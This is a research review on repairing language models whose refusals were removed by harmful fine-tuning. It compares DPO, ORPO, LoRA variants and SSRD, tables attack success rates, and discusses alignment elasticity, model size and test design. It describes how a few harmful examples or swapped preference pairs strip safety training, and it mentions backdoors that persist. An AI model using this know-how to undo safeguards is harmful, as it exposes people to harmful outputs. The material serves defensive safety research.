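Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and p_ref is the probability it assigned before this round of training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight the comparison gets.

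At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one. The bracket is then log 4, σ is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Keeping the probability of the safe answer the same and quartering that of the unsafe one gives the same loss. The DPO loss can therefore fall without the model becoming more likely to produce the safe answer, as long as that answer becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one.

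ORPO, a related method, adds imitation back in:

−log p(safe) − λ log σ(log(odds(safe) / odds(unsafe)))

The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p), and λ sets the weight of the comparison relative to the imitation in the first term. An attacker can use either method by swapping the safe and unsafe answers.

### Six methods on four models

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO and ORPO with four imitation methods: LoRA and three relatives. QLoRA compresses the frozen weights to save memory, AdaLoRA gives more capacity to the matrices that need it, and IA3 only rescales some of the model's internal activity.

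They damaged four models with 390 harmful requests, 30 from each of 13 categories. Each request came with a harmful answer and a refusal. They then repaired two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with pairs of answers from public preference data. One repair set had 950 pairs from safe-rlhf (50 from each of 19 categories), and the other had 500 from hh-rlhf (50 from each of 10 categories). In every run, they trained for five passes through the data.

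The test had 1,900 harmful requests, and three other models judged each answer by majority vote. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after the damage.

| Damaging method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | GLM-4-9B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.1 | 53.1 | 24.8 | 2.2 |
| LoRA | 73.6 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 8.9 |
| QLoRA | 68.2 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 11.0 |
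| AdaLoRA | 76.0 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 2.4 |
| IA3 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 2.1 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 59.6 | 42.7 | 22.6 |
| ORPO | 75.8 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 79.6 |

Gemma 2 resisted everything except ORPO. Even full fine-tuning on the harmful answers, which the researchers tried separately, raised its ASR only to 51.3%.

DPO was one of the weaker methods for damaging Llama's safety, but it generally restored it best, except in models damaged by LoRA or QLoRA. It also lowered Llama's average score on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading more than the other methods did, while Gemma's scores hardly changed. The smaller hh-rlhf set worked less well. With it, none of the four imitation methods lowered the ASR by more than 20 points on Llama models damaged by LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA. One LoRA repair with this set cut Llama's average score from 77.5 to 55.8, which the researchers attribute to the model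 no longer following instructions about answer format.

Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute DPO's success to the variety of safe answers in preference data. They argue that imitation overfits to the wording of those answers, while DPO learns the general preference behind them. But the methods also differed in learning rate, with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the imitation methods and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the preference methods. A DPO repair of a LoRA-damaged model therefore had to counter changes made at almost seven times its own rate, which may be why DPO did worse on those models. The different learning rates also mean that comparing the six methods doesn't isolate the effect of their training objectives.

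### Repairs that made a model less safe

Repair with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the versions of Gemma 2 that the attack had barely affected. Some repairs also raised the ASR on Llama after attacks with IA3 or DPO, the methods that had damaged it least.

A likely reason is that the favoured answer in each preference pair of the repair data only has to be safer than the other answer, so it may still be fairly bad. If a model already refuses 98% of harmful requests, training it to copy such answers is unlikely to make it much safer and could make it less safe. The three methods that harmed Gemma all train it to copy the favoured answers, whereas DPO only trains it on the comparison between the two answers.

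Gong, Ran and colleagues, in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025), found a much worse case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmless mathematics problems, which raised its ASR from 2% to 10%. They then tried to repair it by imitation, using LoRA on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, but the ASR rose to 61%. The model's mathematics score, which had risen from 23.1 to 28.7 with the first fine-tuning, fell to 8.9 after the repair.

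Ten safety examples were enough for Guo and colleagues to repair models damaged by harmless data, so imitation itself is not the problem. The quality of the answers seems to matter more. When Zhang, Li and colleagues repaired Llama 3.1 with ORPO, the 390 refusals written for their attack set worked better than either public set. DPO may therefore do better largely because it is better at learning from mediocre answers, and a provider could avoid mediocre answers by writing better ones.

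### Repairing the internal activity

Gong and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no answers at all. This is SSRD, which came close to the best method in the prompt-format tests described earlier. It gives 50 harmful requests to the original and damaged models and trains a LoRA addition to minimise

(1/50) Σ |e_i(repaired) − e_i(original)|

where e_i is the activity in the last layer at the final token of request i. Yang and colleagues' weight copying also uses the original model's activity as its target, but it copies old weights back, whereas SSRD trains new ones.

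The table compares SSRD with imitation of the 1,000 safe answers, on models damaged by LoRA fine-tuning on 10 or 100 harmful examples. Beaver's developers relied on RLHF alone for its safety. The figures are ASRs in percent on 50 requests, so each request counts for two percentage points. Figures for repaired models are averages of three runs.

| Model and harmful examples | Original | Damaged | Imitation | SSRD |
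|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 10 | 2 | 90 | 64 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 | 2 | 86 | 66 | 26 |
| Beaver-7B, 10 | 40 | 80 | 55 | 21 |
| Beaver-7B, 100 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, 10 | 64 | 80 | 77 | 81 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, 100 | 64 | 92 | 78 | 83 |

SSRD repaired Llama and Beaver well, except for Llama after 100 harmful examples. It also kept almost all of Llama's gain in mathematics from the harmless fine-tuning. It failed on Mistral. Gong and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weak initial safety, but matching the original model would still have lowered the ASR to about 64%. They repaired Mistral at a learning rate five to ten times lower than the one they used for Llama, so the repair may have been too weak.

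### Several rounds of damage and repair

Zhang, Li and colleagues damaged and repaired Llama 3.1 five times, using ORPO for both steps. They trained on the same 390 harmful examples and the same 950 safe-rlhf pairs in every round, and merged each set of changes into the weights before starting the next.

The safe-rlhf repairs worked well, but the repaired model was less safe after each round. The damaged model also became less harmful, so the two ASRs drew closer. General ability declined modestly. Repairing with the 390 refusals gave the same pattern, even though the damage and the repair then used the same pairs with the preference reversed. Repair with hh-rlhf hardly worked. It lowered the ASR from 74% to 63% in the first round, a recovery fraction of about 0.28, and in later rounds the ASR settled at about 77% after both damage and repair.

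Gong and colleagues ran three rounds of damage and repair on each of their three models. Each round used LoRA training on the same 10 harmful examples and SSRD as the repair. Here too, the harmful training gradually lost its effect, but the repairs kept working in most cases, with Mistral again the exception.

Later rounds of harmful training may have done less damage because the repaired models had become harder to corrupt. But both groups reused their harmful examples, and a model trained on the same requests several times could learn to answer those requests harmfully without changing how it responds to others. An attacker with new examples might then do as much damage as in the first round. Repeated training may also make a model less responsive to training of any kind. This would fit the five-round study better than growing robustness does, because the repairs in that study weakened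 along with the damage.

The two studies' results probably differ because the repairs had different targets. SSRD pulls the model back to the same original activity every time, so each round can correct what the previous one missed. The ORPO repairs had no such fixed target, and each one trained the most recently attacked model towards a set of answers. A provider that still has the original model therefore has a reason to use it in every repair, rather than add one round of safety examples after another.

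### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation of why safety training might not last. They treat a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts text well can be used to store it compactly, by giving shorter codes to more probable tokens. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text.

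A model of limited size cannot compress everything equally well, and it saves the most space by favouring its largest dataset. That is the text it first learned from, which is vastly larger than any safety data. Ji and colleagues argue that when a small new dataset arrives, the model's fit to each of the older ones changes in inverse proportion to size:

size of the dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

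If the original text is a million times as large as the safety data, further fine-tuning changes the model's fit to the safety data about a million times as much as its fit to the original text. The tendency to return to the original behaviour is called elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

The proof has gaps. It treats the model as compressing all its datasets at once, but in practice the model trains on them in sequence and no longer sees the earlier text. It also defines fit as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but the paper treats it as worse. The proof therefore supports claims about the size of the changes more than claims about their direction, and the case for elasticity depends mainly on experiments.

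In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B) on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones (forward alignment) and later copies on answers from earlier ones (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.159 going back one step and 0.202 going forward.

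Ji and colleagues conclude that training a model back to an earlier state is easier than training it forward. But the two directions train on different answers, and some text is easier to predict whichever model is learning it. If the earlier copies of the model wrote simpler answers, the inverse loss would be lower even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier state. The gap between the two losses was also very small in some cases on the safety data, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama-2-13B.

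The second experiment is more relevant to repairs. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and used another model to score the safety of their answers. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews, measuring the share of generated text that a classifier labelled positive. Models trained on more safe or positive data started with better scores, but their scores fell faster over the first few unsafe or negative examples and ended up lower. After those first few examples, the decline slowed for all the models.

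The models with extra safety training ended up less safe than those without it, which suggests that such training can't be relied on to protect a model. A faster decline alone would not be surprising, since these models started out safer. Guo and colleagues similarly found that models given 256 extra safety examples became unsafe slightly more easily than stock models when fine-tuned on harmless data.

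None of these experiments damaged a model, repaired it and then damaged it again, so they don't test whether a repair lasts. In the closest run, Ji and colleagues reversed the order of training, using negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards. The models again quickly lost the effects of the earlier training. This suggests that elasticity affects whatever a model learned last from a small dataset, rather than safety training in particular. If that is right, a few safety examples can undo harmful fine-tuning because that training was recent and small. But the repair then becomes the most recent and smallest layer of training, so fine-tuning on the next customer's data could undo it in the same way.

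More recent models show at least part of the predicted pattern. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen by the size of their gradients. For Llama, the examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 15.1%, while those near the middle of the range raised it only to 4.9%.

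The researchers also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fine-tuned Llama to its base version. It was 0.51 after the large-gradient examples and 0.68 after the medium-gradient ones, so the less safe model was also closer to the base model. This is consistent with elasticity but doesn't establish a pull towards the base model, because the large-gradient examples moved the model further from its starting point anyway, and some of that movement could have been towards the base model by chance.

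### Larger models fell faster at first

Ji and colleagues repeated the second experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, using both the safety data and the film reviews. Larger models' scores dropped faster under the first bad examples and more slowly after that. The same trend appeared on film reviews when they used DPO for the second stage, and when they trained on negative reviews first. They also found elasticity in a model with 72 billion parameters, but tested it only on film reviews.

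The amount of text in the first stage of training had a similar effect. The scores of TinyLlama, a small open model, fell faster at first in copies trained on 3 trillion tokens than in copies trained on 2 trillion.

This result gives some reason to doubt that a repair lasts longer in a larger model, but the evidence is not strong. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the faster fall may only show that they learned the bad data faster. The run with the order reversed supports this reading, since larger models also learned the positive reviews faster. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative study of how elasticity grows with size to future work. These were also base models with one round of safety training each, so the experiment did not directly test whether a large repaired model is easier to break than a large original.

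### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could test the repair's durability directly by fine-tuning the original and repaired models on 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and more harmful examples under the same settings, and finding the number at which each model's ASR passes some limit, such as 50%. If the original took 20 examples and the repaired model took five, the repair would have restored the refusals but only a quarter of the resistance to harmful fine-tuning. An ordinary safety test would not show this difference.

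None of these studies reports that comparison. The repeated rounds come closest, but each used a single large amount of harmful data, which can't reveal a threshold. When Zhang, Li and colleagues damaged models with LoRA, 13 harmful examples were enough to raise the ASR substantially in every model but Gemma 2, and the effect levelled off at 65. A test with 390 examples could therefore damage two models equally even if five would have been enough for one and the other needed 50.

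The harmful examples used for the count should be new to both models, for the reason given above. A second test with the old examples would also be useful, because a repaired model that breaks faster on the examples that first damaged it has probably kept some of what it learned from them. Each count also needs several runs, because results can vary widely. In one of Gong and colleagues' experiments, ten harmful examples raised Llama's ASR by 47 points on average, with a standard deviation of 22 over three runs.

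A third model, the original given the same repair training without being damaged first, would help explain the result. If this model and the repaired one lose their refusals at the same point in further fine-tuning, the earlier damage has left no lasting weakness, and any difference from the original comes from the repair data. If the repaired model loses them sooner, the damage remains despite the restored refusals.

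Anyone with access to the weights can run an easier check. Bach and colleagues used VISAGE, which shifts a model's weights in 100 random directions and averages how much safety remains. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.5. After fine-tuning on examples with middling gradients, it scored 65.5, although its ASR had risen only from 2.1% to 5.8%. Measuring a repaired model with an ASR of zero in the same way could show whether changes to its weights disrupt its refusals more easily than the original's. This would not replace the count, because harmful fine-tuning pushes the weights in a chosen direction rather than a random one.

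## Whether larger models need less safety data

Most of the repaired models described so far have between two and nine billion parameters. A provider with a larger model needs to know whether the same few safety examples would repair it. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might need less safety data. But they would also learn more from each harmful example, which might leave more damage to repair.

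Related experiments don't settle whether larger models need less safety data. Bianchi and colleagues saw much the same pattern at 7 and 13 billion parameters when they taught models to refuse for the first time. Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost new safety training faster at first, and in *Sleeper Agents* the planted behaviour persisted most in the largest models.

### One example at three sizes

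Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They damaged the safety training of Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters by fine-tuning each on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on a single safety example. The repair converged within ten passes at all three sizes, and they concluded that recovery does not become less efficient as models grow.

This is evidence that a larger model doesn't need more safety data, at least after this kind of damage. It can't show that a larger model needs less, because the smallest model already recovered with one example, and no model can recover with fewer.

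The number of passes, each a single weight update, could be a finer measure. If the largest model had recovered after three updates and the smallest after nine, the largest would have needed less training. But "within ten passes" gives only an upper limit, and the comparison would also depend on the learning rate, which Zhang and colleagues report as the same for all their repairs. Larger models usually have wider layers, in which each output adds up the effects of more weights, so moving every weight by the same small amount can change the output more. Ten updates may therefore be a stronger repair for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with seven billion.

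Their repair of GPT-4.1 doesn't extend the comparison, because OpenAI has not published the model's size.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that size doesn't matter. They prove that the number of updates a repair needs is at most proportional to

r × (ℓ / μ) × log((L₀ − L\*) / ε)

The logarithm, described earlier, depends on how far the damaged model's loss on the safety data is above its minimum. The other terms describe the shape of the loss:

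- ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move that way.
- μ measures how steep the loss remains away from its minimum. The theorem assumes that ½‖g‖² ≥ μ(L − L\*), where g is the gradient, so training can't stall while the loss is still high.
- r is an upper limit on the effective rank, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one.

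Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 1,000 others. The sum is 20, which is twice the largest curvature, so the effective rank is 2 despite the 1,001 directions. A low effective rank means that a few directions have much higher curvature than the rest.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so Zhang and colleagues call the result dimension-free. But size can still matter through the other terms. If a model ten times as large had 10,000 of the flatter directions, each still with a curvature of 0.01, the curvatures would sum to 110 and the effective rank would be 11, making the limit on the number of updates more than five times as high. The theorem therefore makes repair independent of size only if r and ℓ/μ do not grow with size.

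Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated the safety gradient is, which is not the same as curvature. They measured it only in models with seven or eight billion parameters, not across a wide range of sizes.

Guo and colleagues did measure curvature, using the Fisher matrix. In each weight matrix, the most curved direction held an average of 49% of the total curvature of the top 64 directions for refusals and 27% for science questions, which correspond to effective ranks of about 2 and 4. This suggests that r may be low, although refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which could explain some of the difference. The measurements again come from only one model size. Extra safety training also greatly lowered the largest curvature, so ℓ depends on training, and two sizes of the same model could differ in ℓ because their developers trained them differently.

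There is a more basic problem with using the theorem to explain why repairs are fast. The proof starts from the fact that an update with learning rate η changes the loss by at most

−η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg

where H is a matrix that bounds the curvature. Zhang and colleagues replace gᵀHg with its upper limit rℓ‖g‖². But ℓ is the largest curvature in any direction, so gᵀHg can't exceed ℓ‖g‖² either, and this limit is lower by a factor of r. Using it gives the same theorem without r:

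number of updates at most proportional to (ℓ / μ) × log((L₀ − L\*) / ε)

So the proof doesn't require safety to be low-rank. Any loss that meets the other assumptions has a limit that doesn't include the number of parameters, whether the model is learning to refuse, comply or write recipes. Rank matters more for methods that estimate the gradient by testing random directions, but the repair uses the exact gradient.

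The theorem is also about updates on fixed data, not the number of examples. A low loss on one safety example means the model has learned one answer to one question, but the theorem doesn't establish that the model will refuse other harmful requests.

### Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters

In their weight-copying experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama-2 models on the same five tasks, with the same harmful examples mixed in, so the two sizes can be compared more closely. Both models originally had an ASR of 0%. The table gives ASRs in percent on 700 harmful requests. The repaired models are those damaged with 1,500 harmful examples.

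| Task | 7B, 500 harmful | 13B, 500 harmful | 7B, 1,500 harmful | 13B, 1,500 harmful | 7B, repaired | 13B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.1 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 57.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Detecting AI-written text | 11.6 | 45.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Command-line instructions | 56.3 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 6.6 | 21.7 | 40.6 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
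| Detecting toxic prompts | 46.4 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 57.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Average | 34.8 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 58.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The larger model was easier to damage. With 500 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) was higher than the smaller model's on all five tasks. With 1,500, the difference had mostly disappeared, except on dialogue summaries.

After repair, the larger model had a higher ASR on four tasks, but on three of them the gap was less than one percentage point (seven requests). The only large gap was on detecting AI-written text, and that result seems unstable. The larger model's ASR on this task was 6.7%, but it was 2.9% when Yang and colleagues copied half as many weights per round and 2.7% when they copied twice as many. The smaller model's ASR was 0.7% in both cases.

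The order reversed when the models were damaged with 100 harmful examples and no task data. On HEx-PHI, the repair lowered the ASR from 63.6% to 2.1% for the smaller model and from 60.3% to 0.3% for the larger one. These experiments therefore don't consistently suggest that either size is easier to repair. They also don't compare how much data each size needs, because both repairs used 256 harmful prompts. The method restores a fixed percentage of the weights in each round, so it could restore almost twice as many in the larger model.

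Yang and colleagues tested mixing refusals into the training data, which bears more directly on the question. In detecting AI-written text, 1,500 harmful examples had raised the ASR to 56.4% at both model sizes. Adding an equal number of refusals reduced it to 11.7% for the smaller model and 14.4% for the larger one. Another comparison, apparently with 500 harmful examples, used refusals from a different source. The ASR fell from 11.6% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 9.3% for the larger one. In both comparisons, the same amount of safety data left the larger model no better protected than the smaller one. But the refusals were added during fine-tuning to prevent damage, not afterward to repair it, and the test covered only one task.

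### Size or family?

With the other models that Yang and colleagues repaired, the sizes range from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows ASRs in percent, averaged over the five tasks, after the models were damaged with 1,500 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.6 | 62.7 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.1 | 59.1 | 4.9 | 1.06 |
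| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 55.5 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.7 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 1.11 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 2.4 | 52.7 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 58.6 | 2.4 | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 58.1 | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.4 | 52.9 | 4.6 | 0.96 |

There is no clear trend with size. The three 7B models ended with attack success rates from 1.1% to 6.9%, while Gemma 2B and Llama-2 13B ended with nearly the same rate as each other. The models come from different developers, who used different data and methods for safety training. A difference between Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B could therefore come from their size, their model family or how strongly they refused originally.

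The recovery fraction is more closely related to the original ASR than to model size. The four models that started below 4% have the four lowest fractions, and Mistral, which started highest, has the highest. This is partly due to the starting-point effect described earlier. Comparing models of different sizes by repaired ASR alone can therefore be misleading. The larger of the two Llama 3 models ended at half the ASR of the smaller one, but it also started lower, and their recovery fractions are the same.

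Studies of undamaged models also find that training can matter more than size. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on safety, security and privacy, reports that overall scores rose with size up to about four billion parameters in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It identifies later safety training as the main influence on a model's balance between safety and usefulness. For example, one further-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B became more robust to attacks than the original, while another became much less robust.

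Whether larger models are safer varies between model families. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger Gemma models were safer, but larger Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models were less safe. The researchers caution that the families' safety data and training methods are not directly comparable.

### Other experiments across sizes

Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on only ten harmful examples each, and even the largest model's refusals collapsed.

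*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters the same safety training. With standard DPO, the larger models were much less safe. With a curriculum, which presents the training examples in a planned order, the attack success rate stayed between 8% and 12% at all three sizes. The curriculum's advantage on harmful requests unlike those in training grew from 1.6 percentage points for the smallest model to 29 for the largest. The effect of size therefore depended on the training method, so a result for one kind of repair may not hold for another. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment did not test repair of damaged models.

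Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tries to measure the effect of size directly, and says he found no earlier paper that does so. He models the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as

effort = a × N^α

where N is the model's size and a is a constant. The exponent α determines how fast the effort grows.

A pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters measured the effort needed to correct a behavior as the computation used in training. For false answers, effort was almost constant across model sizes, scaling as N^−0.05, where N is the number of parameters. For risky attitudes that the models expressed, it scaled as N^0.48. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but the study treats that result as undetermined.

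These exponents describe how computation scales with model size N, but they can be roughly converted to numbers of examples. Training on one example takes computation roughly proportional to N, so the number of examples the model sees, counting repeats, should scale as N^(α − 1). For risky attitudes this gives N^−0.52, so a model ten times as large would need about 30% as many examples. When α is 1, the number of examples is the same at every size.

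This is the best sign so far that larger models may need less safety data, but it is only indirect evidence about repairing refusals, because the pilot used questions with two possible answers and did not test refusals. The exponents also moved towards 1 at the larger sizes, so the saving may shrink as models grow. Canale proves that if total effort is a sum of several such power laws, a fit to small models will underestimate how fast effort grows in large ones.

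The pilot also included a planted backdoor. Safety training that used the known trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Knowing the trigger made a large difference regardless of model size.

### A fair test

The quantity to measure is n\*, the smallest number of safety examples that returns a damaged model's ASR to its original level. A fair test could work as follows:

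1. Take at least three sizes of one base model and give each the same safety training.
2. Damage each model to a comparable degree.
3. Repair copies of each damaged model with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 safety examples, then try more doses around the point where the repair begins to work. Keep the number of weight updates fixed, and choose a suitable learning rate for each size.
4. Repeat every dose with several random selections of examples.
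5. Record the smallest dose that reliably brings the ASR within, say, two percentage points of the original, without increasing over-refusal or harming task performance.

Fixing the number of updates separates the effect of more examples from the effect of more training. The repeated selections are necessary because examples vary widely in quality, as the one-example repairs showed. If the larger model happened to get better examples, it would seem to need fewer.

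The damage must also be severe enough that one example can't repair the smallest model. Otherwise n\* could be 1 at every size, as it was for Llama-2. The re-test by Li and colleagues suggests that such damage is easy to produce.

Suppose that n\* turns out to be 40 at 7 billion parameters and 15 at 70 billion. If n\* is proportional to N^b, then

b = log(15/40) / log(70/7) ≈ −0.43

In this invented case, doubling a model's size would reduce the safety data it needs by about a quarter. However, one pass through 15 examples in the larger model would still take almost four times as much computation as one pass through 40 in the smaller model.

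Two model sizes can't establish such a rule, because a curve of this form fits any two points. The rule predicts an n\* of about 31 at 13 billion parameters. A result near 31 would support the rule, while a result of 50 would mean the relationship is not a simple power of size. The exponent b is also sensitive to the gaps between the doses tested. If the researchers had tried only 20 and 40 examples on the smallest model, the true minimum might be 25, which would change b to −0.22.

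### Two ways to match the damage

Researchers could match the damage across model sizes by using the same number of harmful examples for every model, or by training each model until it reaches the same ASR. These methods can give opposite answers. When Yang and colleagues used 500 harmful examples with the task of detecting AI-written text, the ASR was 11.6% for the smaller Llama-2 model and 45.4% for the larger one. Suppose repairing the smaller model took 10 safety examples and repairing the larger one took 30. The larger model would then need three times as much safety data when the models are matched by number of harmful examples.

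To raise the smaller model's attack success rate (ASR) to match the larger model's, the researchers would need between 500 and 1,500 harmful examples. Repairing that heavier damage might take 40 safety examples, compared with 30 for the larger model, so the larger model would need less safety data when the two are matched by ASR.

Each method suits a different purpose. A provider deciding which size of model to offer should match the number of harmful examples, because it can expect customers to upload the same files whichever it chooses. A researcher testing whether size itself makes lost refusals easier to restore should match the ASR, since otherwise the result also reflects how easily each size is damaged.

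Models with the same attack success rate (ASR) may still differ in how much damage their safety training has taken. On command-line instructions, the larger Llama-2 model had an ASR of about 62% after both 500 and 1,500 harmful examples, so the ASR had stopped rising. Comparisons should therefore match models at an ASR well below this ceiling.

The models' internal activity may also differ. Yang and colleagues compared the harmful direction (the average activity on harmful prompts) in the original and damaged models. The cosine similarity averaged 0.58 for the smaller Llama-2 model and 0.40 for the larger one, so by this measure fine-tuning changed the larger model more. But pushing the original models' activity away from the harmful direction raised the ASR to 72.6% for the smaller model and 45.3% for the larger one.

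Researchers could damage models of each size with several amounts of harmful data and find n\* in each case. They could then use the same results to compare sizes at equal numbers of harmful examples or at equal ASR, without choosing between the two in advance.
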